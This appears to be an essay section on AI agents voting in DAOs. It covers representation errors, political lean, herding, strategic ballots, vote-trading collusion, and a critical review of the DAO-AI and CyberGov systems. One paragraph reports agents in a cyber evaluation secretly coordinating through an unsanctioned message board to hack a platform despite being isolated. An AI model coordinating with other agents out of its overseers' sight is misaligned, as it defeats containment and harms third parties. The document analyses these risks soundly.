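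Those questions had the same correct answers for everyone. *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (Qi, Majumdar and Pournaras, 2026) describes a test closer to a DAO's problem. The researchers gave two models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B, short profiles of real respondents to surveys on three US presidential elections. The profiles listed race, gender, age, education, ideology and interest in politics. The models then predicted whether each person had voted Democratic or Republican.

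For the 2020 election, both models' predictions were correct about 85% of the time, and their estimates of the Democratic share of the whole sample were off by only 3.1 and 1.4 points. But Claude's estimate of the Democratic share was 10.6 points too low among men and 3.5 points too high among women. In all three elections, it made the gap between men and women about three times its actual size. Asking again didn't help, because Claude gave the same prediction in all five attempts for more than 99% of respondents.

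Errors about men and women partly cancelled out in this sample, but they might not in a DAO, because tokens are unevenly distributed. If men held 90% of the voting power and the same error rates applied, the total would be off by about nine points. The groups that matter in a DAO may also be developers and traders rather than men and women, and there is no national survey of how developers and traders vote in DAOs.

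Qi and colleagues cite some evidence on the other side, from earlier work by Majumdar and others in which AI-generated choices matched human choices more consistently for the group than for individuals. The two findings are compatible, since adding up votes removes random errors but leaves systematic ones. The profiles also contained little information, and an agent that has interviewed its member should rely less on stereotypes. However, Habermolt's agents often produced similar opinions despite having long memories of their users.

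### Which way models lean

If agents fall back on their model's own views when they have little information about a member, those views affect the vote total. Several studies have found that most models lean left. In *PoliticsBench* (2026), seven of eight models had average scores between 19 and 39 on a scale from −100 (most conservative) to +100 (most liberal). The eighth, Grok, averaged slightly right of centre, but the difference from zero was not statistically significant.

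This lean changes with the user's stated politics. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) asked six models 500 questions on which American Democrats and Republicans disagree. By default, the models' answers were closer to those of Democrats on 70% to 77% of the questions. When the person asking claimed to be a conservative Republican, this fell to between 14% and 43%. Claiming to be a progressive Democrat changed the answers much less. An agent can therefore move far from its default when its member has told it their politics. The greater risk is with members who have told their agents almost nothing, because those agents all start with the same default lean.

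A general lean to the left also doesn't predict every mistake. *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?* (2026) examined the voting advice that a language model gave to a sample of German survey respondents. The model recommended the far-right AfD to 29% of them, compared with 20% under the study's "Expert model" and the 15% who reported voting for the party. Some respondents may have hidden an AfD vote, which could have lowered the 15% figure but can't explain the gap between the model and the "Expert model". The language model also hardly ever recommended Die Linke or the BSW.

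A DAO therefore shouldn't assume it can predict its agents' errors from a test of their political bias. Knowing that a model leans left, for example, is little help in predicting whether it will favour audits over cash reserves.

### Who gains from higher turnout

Agents could still improve on the present system, in which so few members vote that one large holder can decide the result. Suppose someone owns 6% of a DAO's tokens and everyone else disagrees with them. If holders of 10% of tokens vote, the large holder has 60% of the vote and wins alone. If agents raise turnout to 80%, that holder has 7.5% of the vote.

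This doesn't require very accurate agents. Even if they got a fifth of the new votes wrong, the large holder would lose by three to one. But higher turnout wouldn't help in DAOs where the top ten holders hold a majority of the voting power.

In the example, agents cast 70 of every 80 votes. If they all run on one model, a bias that turns six of those 70 votes from "no" to "yes" has the same effect as the large holder changing sides. That is an error of less than 9%, similar to Claude's errors about male voters. The model's maker would gain roughly the influence the large holder lost, perhaps without intending to or even knowing it.

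Members would find this influence harder to see. The blockchain would show votes from thousands of wallets, so power would appear to have spread out when measured by the minimal quorum, the number of the largest voters needed for a majority. The company behind the model may own no tokens and lose nothing if the DAO makes a bad decision. Its model might also vote in many DAOs at once. *Slaying the Dragon* points out that only a few organisations can train the large models these systems depend on, because training costs billions of dollars.

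The operator that runs the agents writes their instructions, so it may have even more influence than the model's maker. Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *From Delegates to Trustees*, created profiles of 100 fictional Americans and had four models vote for them under two kinds of instruction. Under one, the models predicted how the person would vote. Under the other, they estimated how a "yes" or "no" would affect the person's welfare over time, and the researchers chose the option with the higher total.

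Average support for increasing immigration rose from 59% when the models predicted votes to 92% when they judged what was good for people and the researchers gave most weight to the long term. Across the contested policies, the share of GPT-4o's votes that matched its own default position rose from 63% to 83%. Because the voters were fictional, the experiment can't show which result represented them more faithfully. But an operator could shift a result by 33 points this way without changing the model or any member's profile.

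The long-term instruction also moved votes towards expert opinion on questions where experts largely agree, and support for limiting carbon emissions rose from 75% to nearly 100%. A member might want an agent that behaves this way, especially on technical questions about security. But the member should make that choice, because an operator that makes it for everyone is effectively setting the DAO's policy.

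High agent turnout also makes the quorum a weaker safeguard. Agents that vote on everything would always meet it, even for proposals that no human has read. A DAO could require a minimum number of votes cast by members themselves, if it could reliably identify those votes. It could also cap the voting power of agents, but it would then lose some of the extra turnout.

### Agents that respond to one another

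So far, each agent has voted without regard to the others. If agents can see a running total of votes, unsure agents may treat it as evidence and copy the majority.

Suppose the agents for 6,000 of the 10,000 members are sure how to vote, and they correctly cast 3,100 votes for the audit and 2,900 against. The other 4,000 agents are unsure. Their members oppose the audit by 2,300 to 1,700, but the agents see the small majority in favour and follow it. The audit passes with 7,100 votes, or 71%, although only 48% of members want it. Agents that later learn from this vote will conclude that the community strongly supports audits.

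This illustrates what copying could do, without measuring how often it happens. Törnberg and Schimmel's results make copying plausible because they show that models adjust their answers to what they infer a person expects, but their experiment did not include other agents. Hiding the running total would prevent this kind of copying, but agents on the same model could still make the same guess independently.

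Agents can also get a bad result for their members by all voting strategically in the same way. Suppose supporters of treasury plan A hold 40 tokens and, under the Borda count, could make A win by using 10 of them to falsely rank the plans A > C > B. Suppose also that the 40 tokens belong to 40 members with one agent each. If all 40 agents run on the same model and all decide to submit the false ranking, plan C wins with 125 points, against 105 for A and 70 for B, even though C is the last choice of all 40 members.

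*Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (2026) is a benchmark that tests whether a model, given a set of preferences and a voting rule, can find a false ballot that improves the result. The elections are small enough for a program to check every ballot the model could cast. A model that scores well could get better results for the DAO members it represents, but a record of its strategic votes would no longer show what those members prefer.

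Agents that bargain with each other can also benefit their own members at the expense of the group. Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo have equal votes on two grants. The first is worth $5,000 to Ana and costs Ben and Cleo $3,000 each. The second is worth $5,000 to Ben and costs Ana and Cleo $3,000 each. If everyone votes on each grant separately, both fail by two votes to one. If Ana's and Ben's agents agree to support both grants, Ana and Ben each gain $2,000, Cleo loses $6,000, and the group is $2,000 worse off.

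People have long traded votes, and the practice isn't always harmful, since it can help a minority get something it cares about strongly. Agents could make vote trading much easier by negotiating thousands of deals before each vote, and smart contracts might enforce those deals. Members could find it very hard to tell which votes had been traded.

Research on collusion among language-model agents has looked at markets, for example in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026) and *Institutional AI* (2026). *Institutional AI* uses Cournot markets, in which sellers choose how much to produce and can all raise their profits by producing less. A DAO vote has different incentives, so market experiments can suggest what to look for but can't be used to estimate how often voting agents would collude.

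AI agents have also coordinated outside markets. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a report involving the AI evaluation organisation METR, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that OpenAI agents had used an unsanctioned message board to coordinate a hack of the AI platform Hugging Face over several days. This happened in a cyber evaluation, not a DAO. But according to Greenblatt's post of the same name (2026), the roughly 1,200 agents were running in separate isolated environments, so isolation alone does not guarantee that agents will act independently.

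### Effects on members' own views

An agent that learns a member's views can also change them. Chen (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, found that language models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements, though some were more so than others. Those models were arguing for a position. It is not yet known whether a personal agent that only summarises proposals and explains its votes has a similar effect over months.

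If agents influence their members' opinions, the usual test of fidelity, how accurately an agent predicts its member's votes, becomes misleading. Suppose an agent predicts 80% of a member's votes correctly in January and 90% in June. It may have learned more about the member, or the member may have come to agree with it. To tell which, a DAO could show a random half of members their agents' recommendations before they vote. If those members agree with their agents more often than the other half do, the difference measures the agents' influence.

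Agents might also narrow the discussion that members read. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) put open-ended questions to 25 models and collected 50 answers per question from each. The 50 most similar answers to a question came from about eight different models on average, so switching models often didn't produce a new idea. If agents wrote most of a DAO's forum posts, members might mistake many versions of one argument for broad agreement.

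In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026), other researchers dispute the strength of this evidence because answers to the same question naturally resemble one another. Even among pairs of answers that expressed different ideas, 20% to 32% exceeded the similarity threshold that the original study treated as a sign of convergence. The original study's pairs still exceeded it two to three times as often. The critics leave open whether the hivemind is real, but show that changing the prompt reliably makes answers more varied.

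The effect on members' habits is even less certain. People who leave every vote to an agent may get worse at judging proposals, as Low and Duys fear, and then fail to notice when the agent is wrong. But most DAO members don't vote or take part in discussions now, so they have little habit to lose. The few who read proposals closely and explain the problems to everyone else matter more, because if they start relying on agents too, the DAO could lose the human arguments its agents learn from.

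In *Governing AI Agents with Democratic ‘Algorithmic Institutions’*, Almeida, Filgueiras and Mendonça (2026) argue more broadly that AI agents both act within a system and help set its rules. They say people usually respond to problems with agents by adding more automated oversight, which leaves less room for human decisions each time. Their argument is theoretical, but a DAO could easily follow this path by having agents write proposals, vote on them and then check the results.

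### Whether a mix of models would help

One remedy for shared errors is for members to use different models. This would reduce any one company's influence and limit the damage from a fault or an attack that affects only one model. It would do less to correct errors that most models share.

Kim and colleagues found that two models from the same company were more likely to choose the same wrong answer, but only by 6.6 percentage points on one leaderboard and 2.2 on the other, after allowing for other similarities. In their simulated job market, employers did best when they used the latest models from several companies. These models shared more errors than a random selection did, but their greater accuracy outweighed the loss of diversity.

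A mixture of models cancels errors only if the models err in opposite directions, so it may achieve little. In the election study, Claude's estimate of the 2012 Democratic share among men was 8.5 points too low and Llama's was 12 points too low. Assigning half the men to each model would leave an error of about 10 points, which is worse than using Claude alone. For 2020, Claude's error was 10.6 points and Llama's was 2.7, so a mixture would be better than Claude but worse than Llama.

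To avoid shared mistakes, choosing models by how differently they behave works better than choosing them by company. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, compared 38 models by compressing their answers to open-ended questions. Two texts with similar patterns take up less space when compressed together, so this roughly measures how alike the models are. They also checked how often pairs of models made the same mistakes on ten other sets of questions, after correcting for chance. The score for shared mistakes was 0.167 among the most similar pairs and 0.086 among the most different. Comparing only the meaning of the answers didn't reveal this pattern.

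An agent could also use several models to predict how a member would vote. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) combined models' forecasts on 94 questions, using a method that had learned how their errors differed. The combined forecasts were more accurate than any single model's, but much less accurate than a prediction market's. The method has to learn from cases with known answers, which for a personal agent are the member's own votes, and these are often few.

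Changing the information agents receive can matter as much as changing the model. When Qi and colleagues removed gender from the 2020 profiles, Claude's largest error for either gender fell by 42%, with almost no loss of accuracy. Removing race made errors larger, and telling Claude not to under-represent racial groups roughly doubled its largest error for any racial group in two of the three elections. Well-meant instructions can therefore increase errors, so a DAO needs to test each change on its own members.

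The most direct check is to ask a random sample of members how they would vote and compare their answers with their agents' votes. In the audit example, a sample of 1,000 members should show agents overstating support by 5.3 points, with a margin of error of about 1.6 points. Subtracting this from the reported 53.3% gives 48%, and even the top of the range is below half. A poll of the same 1,000 people that ignored their agents' votes would have a margin of error of about 3.1 points, too wide to tell whether support was above half. Comparing members' answers with their agents' votes had a similar advantage in Gudiño-Rosero's Brazilian data.

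The DAO could delay execution and ask members to vote themselves, but it shouldn't replace the official result with this estimate, since that would count votes nobody cast. The check needs a larger sample when a few wallets hold most of the tokens, and it fails if only enthusiasts reply. Paying the sampled members for their time might help, and would cost much less than paying everyone to study every proposal.

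## A single agent that votes for the whole community

A community agent makes one choice on behalf of everyone in a DAO. No single member can say whether that choice was right, so researchers usually compare it with the result of a real vote. In *DAO-AI* (Capponi, Gliozzo and colleagues, 2025), an agent cast simulated votes on 3,383 past proposals from eight DAOs. It picked the winning option 92.5% of the time, compared with 76.6% for the average human voter.

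Most of the proposals were easy to predict, so the results support a narrower conclusion than the ones two papers have drawn from them. Capponi and colleagues conclude that such an agent could stand in for an average voter. Xia and colleagues, who call their study the most systematic evaluation to date, say it suggests that language models can already approximate the median voter.

### How the agent decides

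The agent starts with a link to a proposal on Snapshot and gathers information with four tools. One fetches the text, the options and the voting record. Another finds the forum discussion and estimates whether the comments are positive or negative. A third tracks how the votes accumulated, including which option led at each stage and whether support jumped suddenly. The last examines the price of the DAO's token and its total value locked, which is the value of the assets that users have deposited, for three days on either side of the vote.

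All this goes into a prompt for gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, which chooses one option and writes a justification. Capponi and colleagues tested only this configuration. The model is now several generations old, so its failures don't show what current models can do.

The prompt instructs the model to choose the option that will maximise the DAO's long-term growth. The model may use the running total as evidence but should choose independently. If its choice differs from the leading option, it should assume that its advice serves the DAO's lasting benefit. It must report whether its vote reflects the community's views, but the prompt doesn't require it to follow them.

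A high match rate therefore shows that an agent pursuing growth, as gpt-4o-mini interprets it, usually votes the same way as the community. It is weak evidence of how the agent would vote if members knowingly chose something other than growth, such as an expensive grant for a cause they care about.

The sample also affects the result. Just over half of the proposals (1,715) came from two related DAOs, Balancer and Aura. The largest category, with 781 proposals, covered changes to settings such as how much users may borrow against their deposits. A quarter of all proposals drew ten voters or fewer, so the "community" the agent matched was sometimes very small.

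### What the scores count

Suppose the $200,000 audit passes with 70% of the voting power, but only 40% of the wallets that voted supported it. If the agent chooses "yes", it gets these scores:

| Measure | What it counts | Audit example | Average over all proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome match | Whether the agent chose the winning option | Match | 92.5% |
| Majority share | Voting power behind the winning option | 0.70 | 0.94 |
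| Token agreement | Voting power behind the agent's option | 0.70 | 0.912 |
| Headcount agreement | Share of voters who chose the agent's option | 0.40 | 0.908 |

If the agent chose "no", its token agreement would be 0.30 and its headcount agreement 0.60. The first score defines consensus by token weight and the second by headcount, so an agent can improve on one while getting worse on the other.

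Human voters get a different score, based on how often they chose the winning option. Suppose a member votes on two proposals, using 100 tokens on the winning side of one and 300 tokens on the losing side of the other. Their headcount score is 50%, because they were on the winning side in one of two votes. Their token score is 25%, because 100 of their 400 tokens backed a winning option.

Capponi and colleagues compare the agent's average agreement with the median of these human scores, which puts the agent at a disadvantage because the two are on different scales. A human who always picks the winner scores 1, but an agent that does the same scores only the average majority share, about 0.94, because every close vote has some members on the losing side.

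The reported comparison of 0.912 for the agent with 0.908 for humans has a more serious problem. The "human" figure matches the agent's headcount agreement, which the paper gives elsewhere as 0.9083. Likewise, the human median of 0.96, reported against 0.99 for the agent, is also the agent's median headcount agreement. The most likely explanation is a labelling error. If so, these numbers compare the agent with itself under two ways of counting, and they cannot be used to judge whether it outperforms people.

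### The average voter

The gap between 92.5% and 76.6% is based on a separate human benchmark, which covers people who voted on at least five proposals. A different weakness here is that the agent and the voters didn't face the same proposals. The agent decided all 3,383, including thousands of near-unanimous ones. Many people may vote only on controversial proposals, where they would be on the losing side more often. The average also gives someone with five votes as much weight as someone with 500.

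Capponi and colleagues also break the results down by type of proposal:

| Type of proposal | Proposals | Humans | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two options, change | 2,553 | 94.3% | 99.1% |
| Two options, no change | 398 | 61.2% | 63.7% |
| More options, change | 360 | 83.3% | 89.1% |
| More options, no change | 71 | 42.1% | 35.7% |

If each proposal type is weighted by its number of proposals, the human average is about 88% and the agent's lead shrinks from 16 percentage points to a little over four. Humans do better than the agent on the type with the fewest proposals.

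It is also unclear why matching the outcome should count as success for an individual voter. Voting against a popular proposal isn't a mistake, since the member may have understood it perfectly and disagreed. An agent that replaced this member and always sided with the majority would improve the score while removing an objection from the record.

### A rule that always approves

A simple baseline for the agent's 92.5% is a rule that approves every proposal. Capponi and colleagues don't report this baseline, but data from Balietti and colleagues allow a rough estimate. In a sample of about 46,000 Snapshot proposals that members could approve or reject, they approved 86.7%. At that rate, approving everything would beat the average voter's 76.6% by about ten points.

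The agent still seems to do better than the rule by about six points, but the 86.7% covers thousands of DAOs between 2020 and 2023. If the eight DAOs in the experiment approved more than 92.5% of their proposals, the agent did worse than the rule.

Approval was overwhelming in some of them. *DAO-AI* reports that in at least three-quarters of its proposals, the winning option had 98% or more of the voting power. *The Vulnerable Nature of Decentralized Governance in DeFi* (2023) studied three of the DAOs in the experiment and found that 76.1% of Aave's proposals, 66.7% of Uniswap's and 61.2% of Balancer's passed with a 99% majority. *Democracy for DAOs* (2025) reports an average approval rate of about 96.8% in a group of DAOs on another blockchain, the Internet Computer.

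The breakdown by type might give a better baseline, depending on what "change" means. A note in the paper defines it as what the proposal asks for, while a table caption refers to the direction of the decision. If it describes the decision, members approved 2,553 of the 2,951 two-option proposals, so always voting "yes" would have matched 86.5% of the outcomes, compared with the agent's 94.3%. The agent would have recognised nearly two-thirds of the rejections while wrongly opposing only about 1% of the approved proposals. The three models in the PowerDAO test lacked this skill, since always voting "yes" beat all of them. If "change" describes the proposal, the table doesn't show how many rejections the agent caught.

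### Why approval is so common

High approval doesn't necessarily mean that members are enthusiastic about every proposal, since many unpopular ideas never get past the forum to a vote. Shareholders also approve nearly everything management proposes, partly because management decides what to propose.

The 27.1-point advantage that Balietti and colleagues found for approving options fell to 7.7 points among proposals whose author voted. Much of the apparent general preference for approval is therefore associated with the author's own support. However, the approval advantage was 45 to 52 points in the DAOs that manage the largest deposits, which include Aave, Balancer, Lido and Uniswap, four of the eight DAOs in the experiment. These estimates are imprecise, but they are consistent with the idea that large DAOs do more of their filtering before the vote.

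The text of a proposal also tends to favour approval. Balietti and colleagues asked four language models whether each proposal's wording steered readers towards a particular vote. The models detected steering in 27% to 47% of proposals, and in at least 99.8% of those cases the wording favoured approval. An agent reading a proposal is often reading an argument by someone who wants it to pass. If the agent tends to accept such arguments, it will match most outcomes without knowing much about the members. For this reason, CyberGov, a voting system on the Polkadot blockchain, instructs its models not to be agreeable.

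### Contested proposals

The experiment's most informative cases are the 156 proposals whose winning option had 60% or less of the voting power. The agent matched 54.2% of these outcomes, with a rate of 58.1% on proposals with two options and 42.1% on those with more. Only 118 of the proposals had two options, so the margin of error for that group is about nine points, and the 58.1% rate is statistically hard to distinguish from a coin toss.

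Contested proposals made up less than 5% of the total, so they barely affect the headline figure. But a community agent with real voting power would be most likely to change the outcome on these proposals, because when 98% of the voting power is on one side, the DAO gets the same result with or without the agent.

On the contested proposals, the agent's headcount agreement was 0.668, but its token agreement was 0.453. Capponi and colleagues infer that the agent tends to side with the majority of voters against coalitions of large holders. Members who want every voter to count equally might welcome that. But no one had instructed the agent to favour small holders, and in a DAO that weights votes by tokens, it would be departing from the official rule in the closest votes.

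The winning option's average share of the voting power was 0.374, lower than the 0.453 for the option the agent chose. This would be impossible if the winner were always the option with the most voting power. One possible explanation is that some proposals failed for lack of a quorum. A proposal with 95% support but too few votes might count as a rejection, which would make the "winning" side's share only 5% and put the proposal in the contested group. That group would then include proposals with low turnout as well as those that divided the community.

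Capponi and colleagues say the agent keeps its advantage over typical voters in these harder cases, for which they report no human match rate. Supporting the claim would require comparing the agent with typical voters on the same 156 proposals.

The agent also disagreed with the result on roughly 184 proposals in which the winner had more than 60% of the voting power. These may be the worse errors for a representative, because the agent went against a clear majority, whereas either choice in a close vote will disappoint many members. Capponi and colleagues list audits of groups of errors as future work, and such an audit could show whether the agent misread the proposals or saw risks that members missed.

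### Information the agent might have had

The 92.5% figure comes from the end of the voting period, when the agent could see how people had voted. A program that copied the leading option at that point would have matched nearly every outcome, so the figure doesn't measure how well the agent predicts votes. The agent's lower match rate suggests that it followed its instruction to decide independently.

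The figure from before voting began is more useful. The agent matched 91.7% of outcomes using the text of the proposal, the proposer's reputation and similar past cases. Between the start and the end of voting, it changed its choice on 134 proposals, or 4%, for a net gain of about 26 correct answers. At most about 80 of those changes can have been corrections, and in that case the other 54 replaced a right answer with a wrong one. Neither the discussion nor the running total changed the agent's choice on the other 96% of proposals.

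The model might also have learned some of the outcomes during training, since Snapshot votes and forum threads are public. This is an inference, because Capponi and colleagues don't give the dates of the proposals or test for memorised results. *DAO-AI* uses 1,923 proposals from Aave, Balancer, Lido and Uniswap. Balietti and colleagues' data, which end in November 2023, contain 1,343 proposals from the same four DAOs. If both drew on the same records, around 70% of the proposals in *DAO-AI* were decided more than six months before OpenAI released the model, gpt-4o-mini, in July 2024.

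A model may not have memorised a proposal's result even if the proposal was in its training data. A small model could easily retain a famous dispute but not the details of a vote on lending limits. The effect of memorisation could be large or negligible, and starting the agent before the vote doesn't remove it, because anything the model has memorised is available from the beginning. Comparing the agent's performance on proposals from before and after the end of the model's training would help to show how large the effect is. Researchers could also give the model only a proposal's title and date and ask for the result.

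### Whether the agent's choices were good for the DAO

A community agent might disagree with members and still make better decisions. To test this, Capponi and colleagues checked whether the token price and the total value locked rose after votes. They conclude that the agent's choices were economically valid and no worse than the members' own.

For the largest group of proposals, the two-option ones labelled "change", the price rose after 45.9% of the agent's choices and 45.7% of the members' choices. Deposits rose after 51.6% of the agent's choices and 51.4% of the members'. The agent and the members made the same choice on 99.1% of these proposals, so the two sets of results could hardly differ.

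Only the disagreements could show whether the agent or the DAO had better judgment, and this method can't assess them properly. If the agent opposed the audit and the DAO bought it anyway, the price change that followed was a reaction to the purchase. Nobody observed how the price would have changed if the DAO hadn't bought the audit.

The summary of the results is also more favourable than the full table. It gives a range of 46% to 52% for how often prices rose after the agent's choices, but omits the 71 proposals that had more than two options and were labelled "no change". For those proposals, the price rose after 32% of the agent's choices, compared with 47.1% of the members'. The group is small and the difference may well be due to chance, but this result doesn't support the claim that the agent did as well as the members or better.

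Even a consistent price rise would be weak evidence. Three days is too short to judge most grants or security measures, and the whole crypto market can move for unrelated reasons. The researchers plan to track DAOs before and after they adopt an agent and compare them with similar DAOs that don't adopt one, which would be a much better way to estimate economic effects.

### CyberGov on Polkadot

A few projects have let AI vote in live organisations. CyberGov votes on spending proposals on Polkadot, whose token holders decide by referendum how to use a common treasury. The Web3 Foundation, which supports Polkadot, lends voting power to selected delegates and chose CyberGov as one of them. CyberGov therefore gets its authority from a foundation, not from the members whose treasury it helps to spend.

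Karim Jedda, who developed the system, describes how it works in the report *Cybergov V0*. A program checks every hour for new proposals and collects their text. One model cleans up and summarises the material, and then three others evaluate it separately from different points of view. The system combines their answers into a single vote of "aye", "nay" or "abstain" and publishes the reasons. If a proposal relies heavily on external links, the system should abstain, because someone could change the linked pages after the vote.

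Jedda argues that a majority vote of three models is more reliable than a single model's judgment if each model is right more than half the time. For example, if each is right 60% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority will be right 64.8% of the time. But language models share many errors, and if all three made the same mistakes, the majority would still be right only 60% of the time.

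"Right" here means reaching a sound judgment, which isn't the same as matching what Polkadot's members want. Jedda says the first version can assess whether a proposal looks good but not whether the team behind it will deliver. Anyone who disagrees with a vote can publicly request another or suggest changes to the models' instructions.

Public records show that all three models abstained on *Exploring Protocol Revenue to Strengthen Polkadot's Treasury*. On another referendum, a model called Caspar abstained because the proposal was only a correction notice and requested no money. CYBERGOV published that explanation with a warning that the models' interpretations can be wrong. Both decisions are reasonable, but a handful of explanations don't show how often the system agrees with members or how it handles large, disputed payments.

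In *Decentralized Voices Cohort 5 Application*, Internoun asked the same programme for voting power for GoverNoun, an AI agent that the application describes as already live on Ethereum. The application shows that Internoun planned for GoverNoun to vote on Polkadot, but it doesn't show whether the agent has voted there.

### Borrowed votes on Arbitrum

Event Horizon, the platform that ran more than 200 agents at its peak, shows how a community can lose track of what it authorised. In September 2024 the DAO of Arbitrum, a network built on top of Ethereum, lent the platform the votes of 7 million ARB tokens from its treasury for one year. The loan was meant to give a voice to people with useful opinions but few tokens. Event Horizon's *The mission*, a review written halfway through the loan, says that the platform's mandate had always been to increase the number of voters.

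The platform then moved towards AI. According to Event Horizon's *Agentic Governance Initiative [AGI]*, each user could create an agent that received a small share of the borrowed votes and followed the user's general preferences. Users could ask for its reasons, change its instructions or override it. The tokens behind those votes belonged to the whole DAO, so an agent could follow its user perfectly while the programme as a whole departed from what the DAO had approved.

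In May 2025, L2BEAT's *[RFC] Proposal to Adjust the Voting Power of the Arbitrum Community Pool* objected that the programme had not fulfilled its original promise and that the DAO had never approved the change to AI voting. By then Event Horizon was the DAO's 19th largest delegate, almost entirely because of the treasury's tokens. L2BEAT, a governance delegate, offered members three options: acknowledge the change and leave the 7 million votes in place, acknowledge it and cut the votes to 100,000, or end the programme and return the tokens to the treasury.

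The delegates who replied understood the problem differently. Curia voted to end the programme because the programme no longer matched its purpose. In the proposal's thread, one delegate voted for the cut and called the change unauthorised, but gave Event Horizon credit for voting consistently. Another participant complained that nobody knew what values guided the agents or where to see their voting record, but had seen no harm from the votes in nearly a year.

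Another delegate was sceptical about AI voting but preferred to leave the votes in place, because Arbitrum was struggling to reach its quorum and was considering lowering it from 5% to 4.5%. The delegate estimated that withdrawing 7 million active votes would cancel about a quarter of the benefit of lowering the quorum. The agents' votes therefore helped the DAO however they were cast. This is a poor reason to keep an agent, since a program that voted at random would help just as much.

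Event Horizon supported L2BEAT's proposal and left the size of the delegation to the DAO. Nobody in these exchanges pointed to a vote that the agents got wrong. The dispute was about who had agreed to let them vote, so a higher match rate with past outcomes wouldn't have settled it.

### A better test

A better experiment would measure members' preferences directly and use the official result only as a second comparison. Before the experiment begins, the DAO should state whether the agent is meant to follow the majority of tokens or the majority of voters, and the agent's prompt should include that instruction. Otherwise the agent might pursue growth while the researchers measure its agreement with the majority of voters and the members care about the token-weighted result.

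The proposals should be new so that the model cannot remember their results. The agent makes its choice before voting opens, and the researchers store that choice where nobody can alter it. CyberGov already publishes a digital fingerprint of its data with each vote, and a similar method would work here.

The researchers then ask a random sample of members what they want before showing them the agent's choice or any running vote total. The sample should include people who don't usually vote. For a token-weighted result, it should include every very large token holder and a random selection of the rest. Members say which option they prefer, how strongly they feel about it, and why. Their reasons let the researchers tell later whether the agent misunderstood the proposal or the community.

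In a headcount, a sample of 500 has a margin of error of about 4.4 points. It can usually identify the majority when members split 55 to 45, but not when they split 51 to 49. The agent should therefore estimate the level of support as well as choose an option. If 51% of members want the audit, an agent that estimates 49% picks the losing side but judges the community's view much more accurately than one that estimates 95% and picks the winning side.

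Researchers should compare the agent with simple rules on the same proposals, such as always approving, copying the proposal's author, or following a well-known human delegate. They should report how many of the community's approvals and how many of its rejections the agent and each rule matched. An agent that does no better than copying the author adds little, given how much support the options chosen by authors receive.

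Researchers should score the agent separately on contested cases. They should identify these cases from members' answers rather than the final count, so that they don't count a failed quorum as a contested case. They would need nearly 200 contested cases to reliably tell an agent that is right 60% of the time from a coin toss. If contested cases are as rare as in *DAO-AI*, that means collecting more than 4,000 proposals, which a single DAO could take decades to produce. Researchers could instead pool proposals from many DAOs, select difficult ones, or ask members about realistic invented ones. They should report results for the invented proposals separately, because people may answer differently when no money is at stake.

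Jansen and Verdot suggest letting the model abstain when it is uncertain. This makes sense for contested cases, but the score then has to include how often the agent abstains, because an agent that decides only unanimous proposals could be right every time and still be useless.

After each round, members should see the agent's choice and be able to dispute it. Low and Duys point out that even an accurate digital copy of a person leaves that person no way to step in when the copy is wrong or their view changes. For an agent that represents a whole community, the researchers could check whether a correction that most members support changes its choices on later proposals, and whether a correction from one persistent member does too.

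## Competing AI systems checked against human juries

A DAO can let many AI models answer the same questions, ask a few people to answer some of those questions carefully, and use the models whose answers are closest to the people's. This way, it doesn't have to decide in advance which model to trust. Buterin proposed this in February 2025, in the essay that argued against putting one model in charge. He described it as using AI as the engine and humans as the steering wheel.

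The rule for comparing answers is fixed, public and short enough for members to check. Anyone can submit answers, using any model or none. Nobody has to inspect the models, because the rule applies only to the answers. The owner of a better model can enter it without the DAO voting on an upgrade. People judge what matters, but only for a small sample of the questions.

### Distilled human judgement

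Buterin calls one version of this distilled human judgement. It suits a DAO that has to answer many similar questions. Suppose the lending service wants to divide $100,000 among 200 free software projects that its code relies on. They form 19,900 possible pairs, far too many for people to compare. The DAO could proceed as follows:

1. Each entrant submits a full list that gives every project a share of the money, with the shares adding up to 1.
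2. The DAO draws a sample of pairs and asks jurors which project in each pair is worth more, and by what factor. Entrants don't know these answers when they submit.
3. A public formula scores each list against the jurors' answers.
4. The DAO finds the mixture of lists that fits the answers best and pays the projects accordingly.
5. Entrants share a prize, for example in proportion to each list's weight in the mixture.

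If a juror says that project B is worth *r* times as much as project A, and a list gives them shares *x*ᴬ and *x*ᴮ, the list's score is:

Σ (log *x*ᴮ − log *x*ᴬ − log *r*)²

The sum covers all the jurors' comparisons, and a lower score is better. Because the formula uses logarithms, it penalises overestimating a ratio as much as underestimating it by the same factor. If a juror says B is worth twice as much as A, a list that makes B worth four times as much is penalised the same as one that makes them equal.

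If a juror says B is worth twice as much as A (*r* = 2), a list that gives A 0.2 and B 0.5 makes B worth 2.5 times as much and scores about 0.05. A list that gives both 0.3 scores about 0.48, which is a worse fit. Mixing three parts of the first list with one part of the second gives A 0.225 and B 0.45, which matches the juror exactly. A mixture will not match hundreds of comparisons exactly, but it can still fit them better than any single list because the entrants' errors partly offset one another.

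Squaring the errors gives extreme answers a lot of influence. If a list makes B worth twice as much as A, a juror who says "5 times" adds 0.84 to the score, while one who says "999 times" adds 38.6, or 46 times as much. Niemerg reports in *Lessons from Building Verdict* that a juror rated the programming language Solidity 999 times as valuable as Remix, a tool for writing programs in it. After the calculation reconciled this with everyone else's answers, Solidity's share of the funding came to roughly 25%, a consequence the juror had no way of seeing.

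One remedy is the Huber loss, a penalty that grows with the square of the error when the error is small but only linearly when it is large. If the change from one to the other is set at an error of 1, the "999 times" answer would count about 14 times as much as the "5 times" answer.

### The Deep Funding rounds

Deep Funding has tried the method on open-source software, which is free for anyone to use and often earns little. It is meant to divide money among Ethereum's main software projects and then among the components they depend on. For example, a project with a 10% share of a $350,000 fund would be due $35,000. If jurors judged that 80% of its value came from its own work, it would keep $28,000 and pass $7,000 to its dependencies.

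Two rounds have produced enough data to examine. The second is part of GG24, the 24th grants round of the funding platform Gitcoin. The figures come mainly from Niemerg, who built the second round's jury software, and from a progress report by the organisers, *Deep Funding GG24 Web3 Tooling and Infra Round*.

| | Trial | GG24 round |
|---|---|---|
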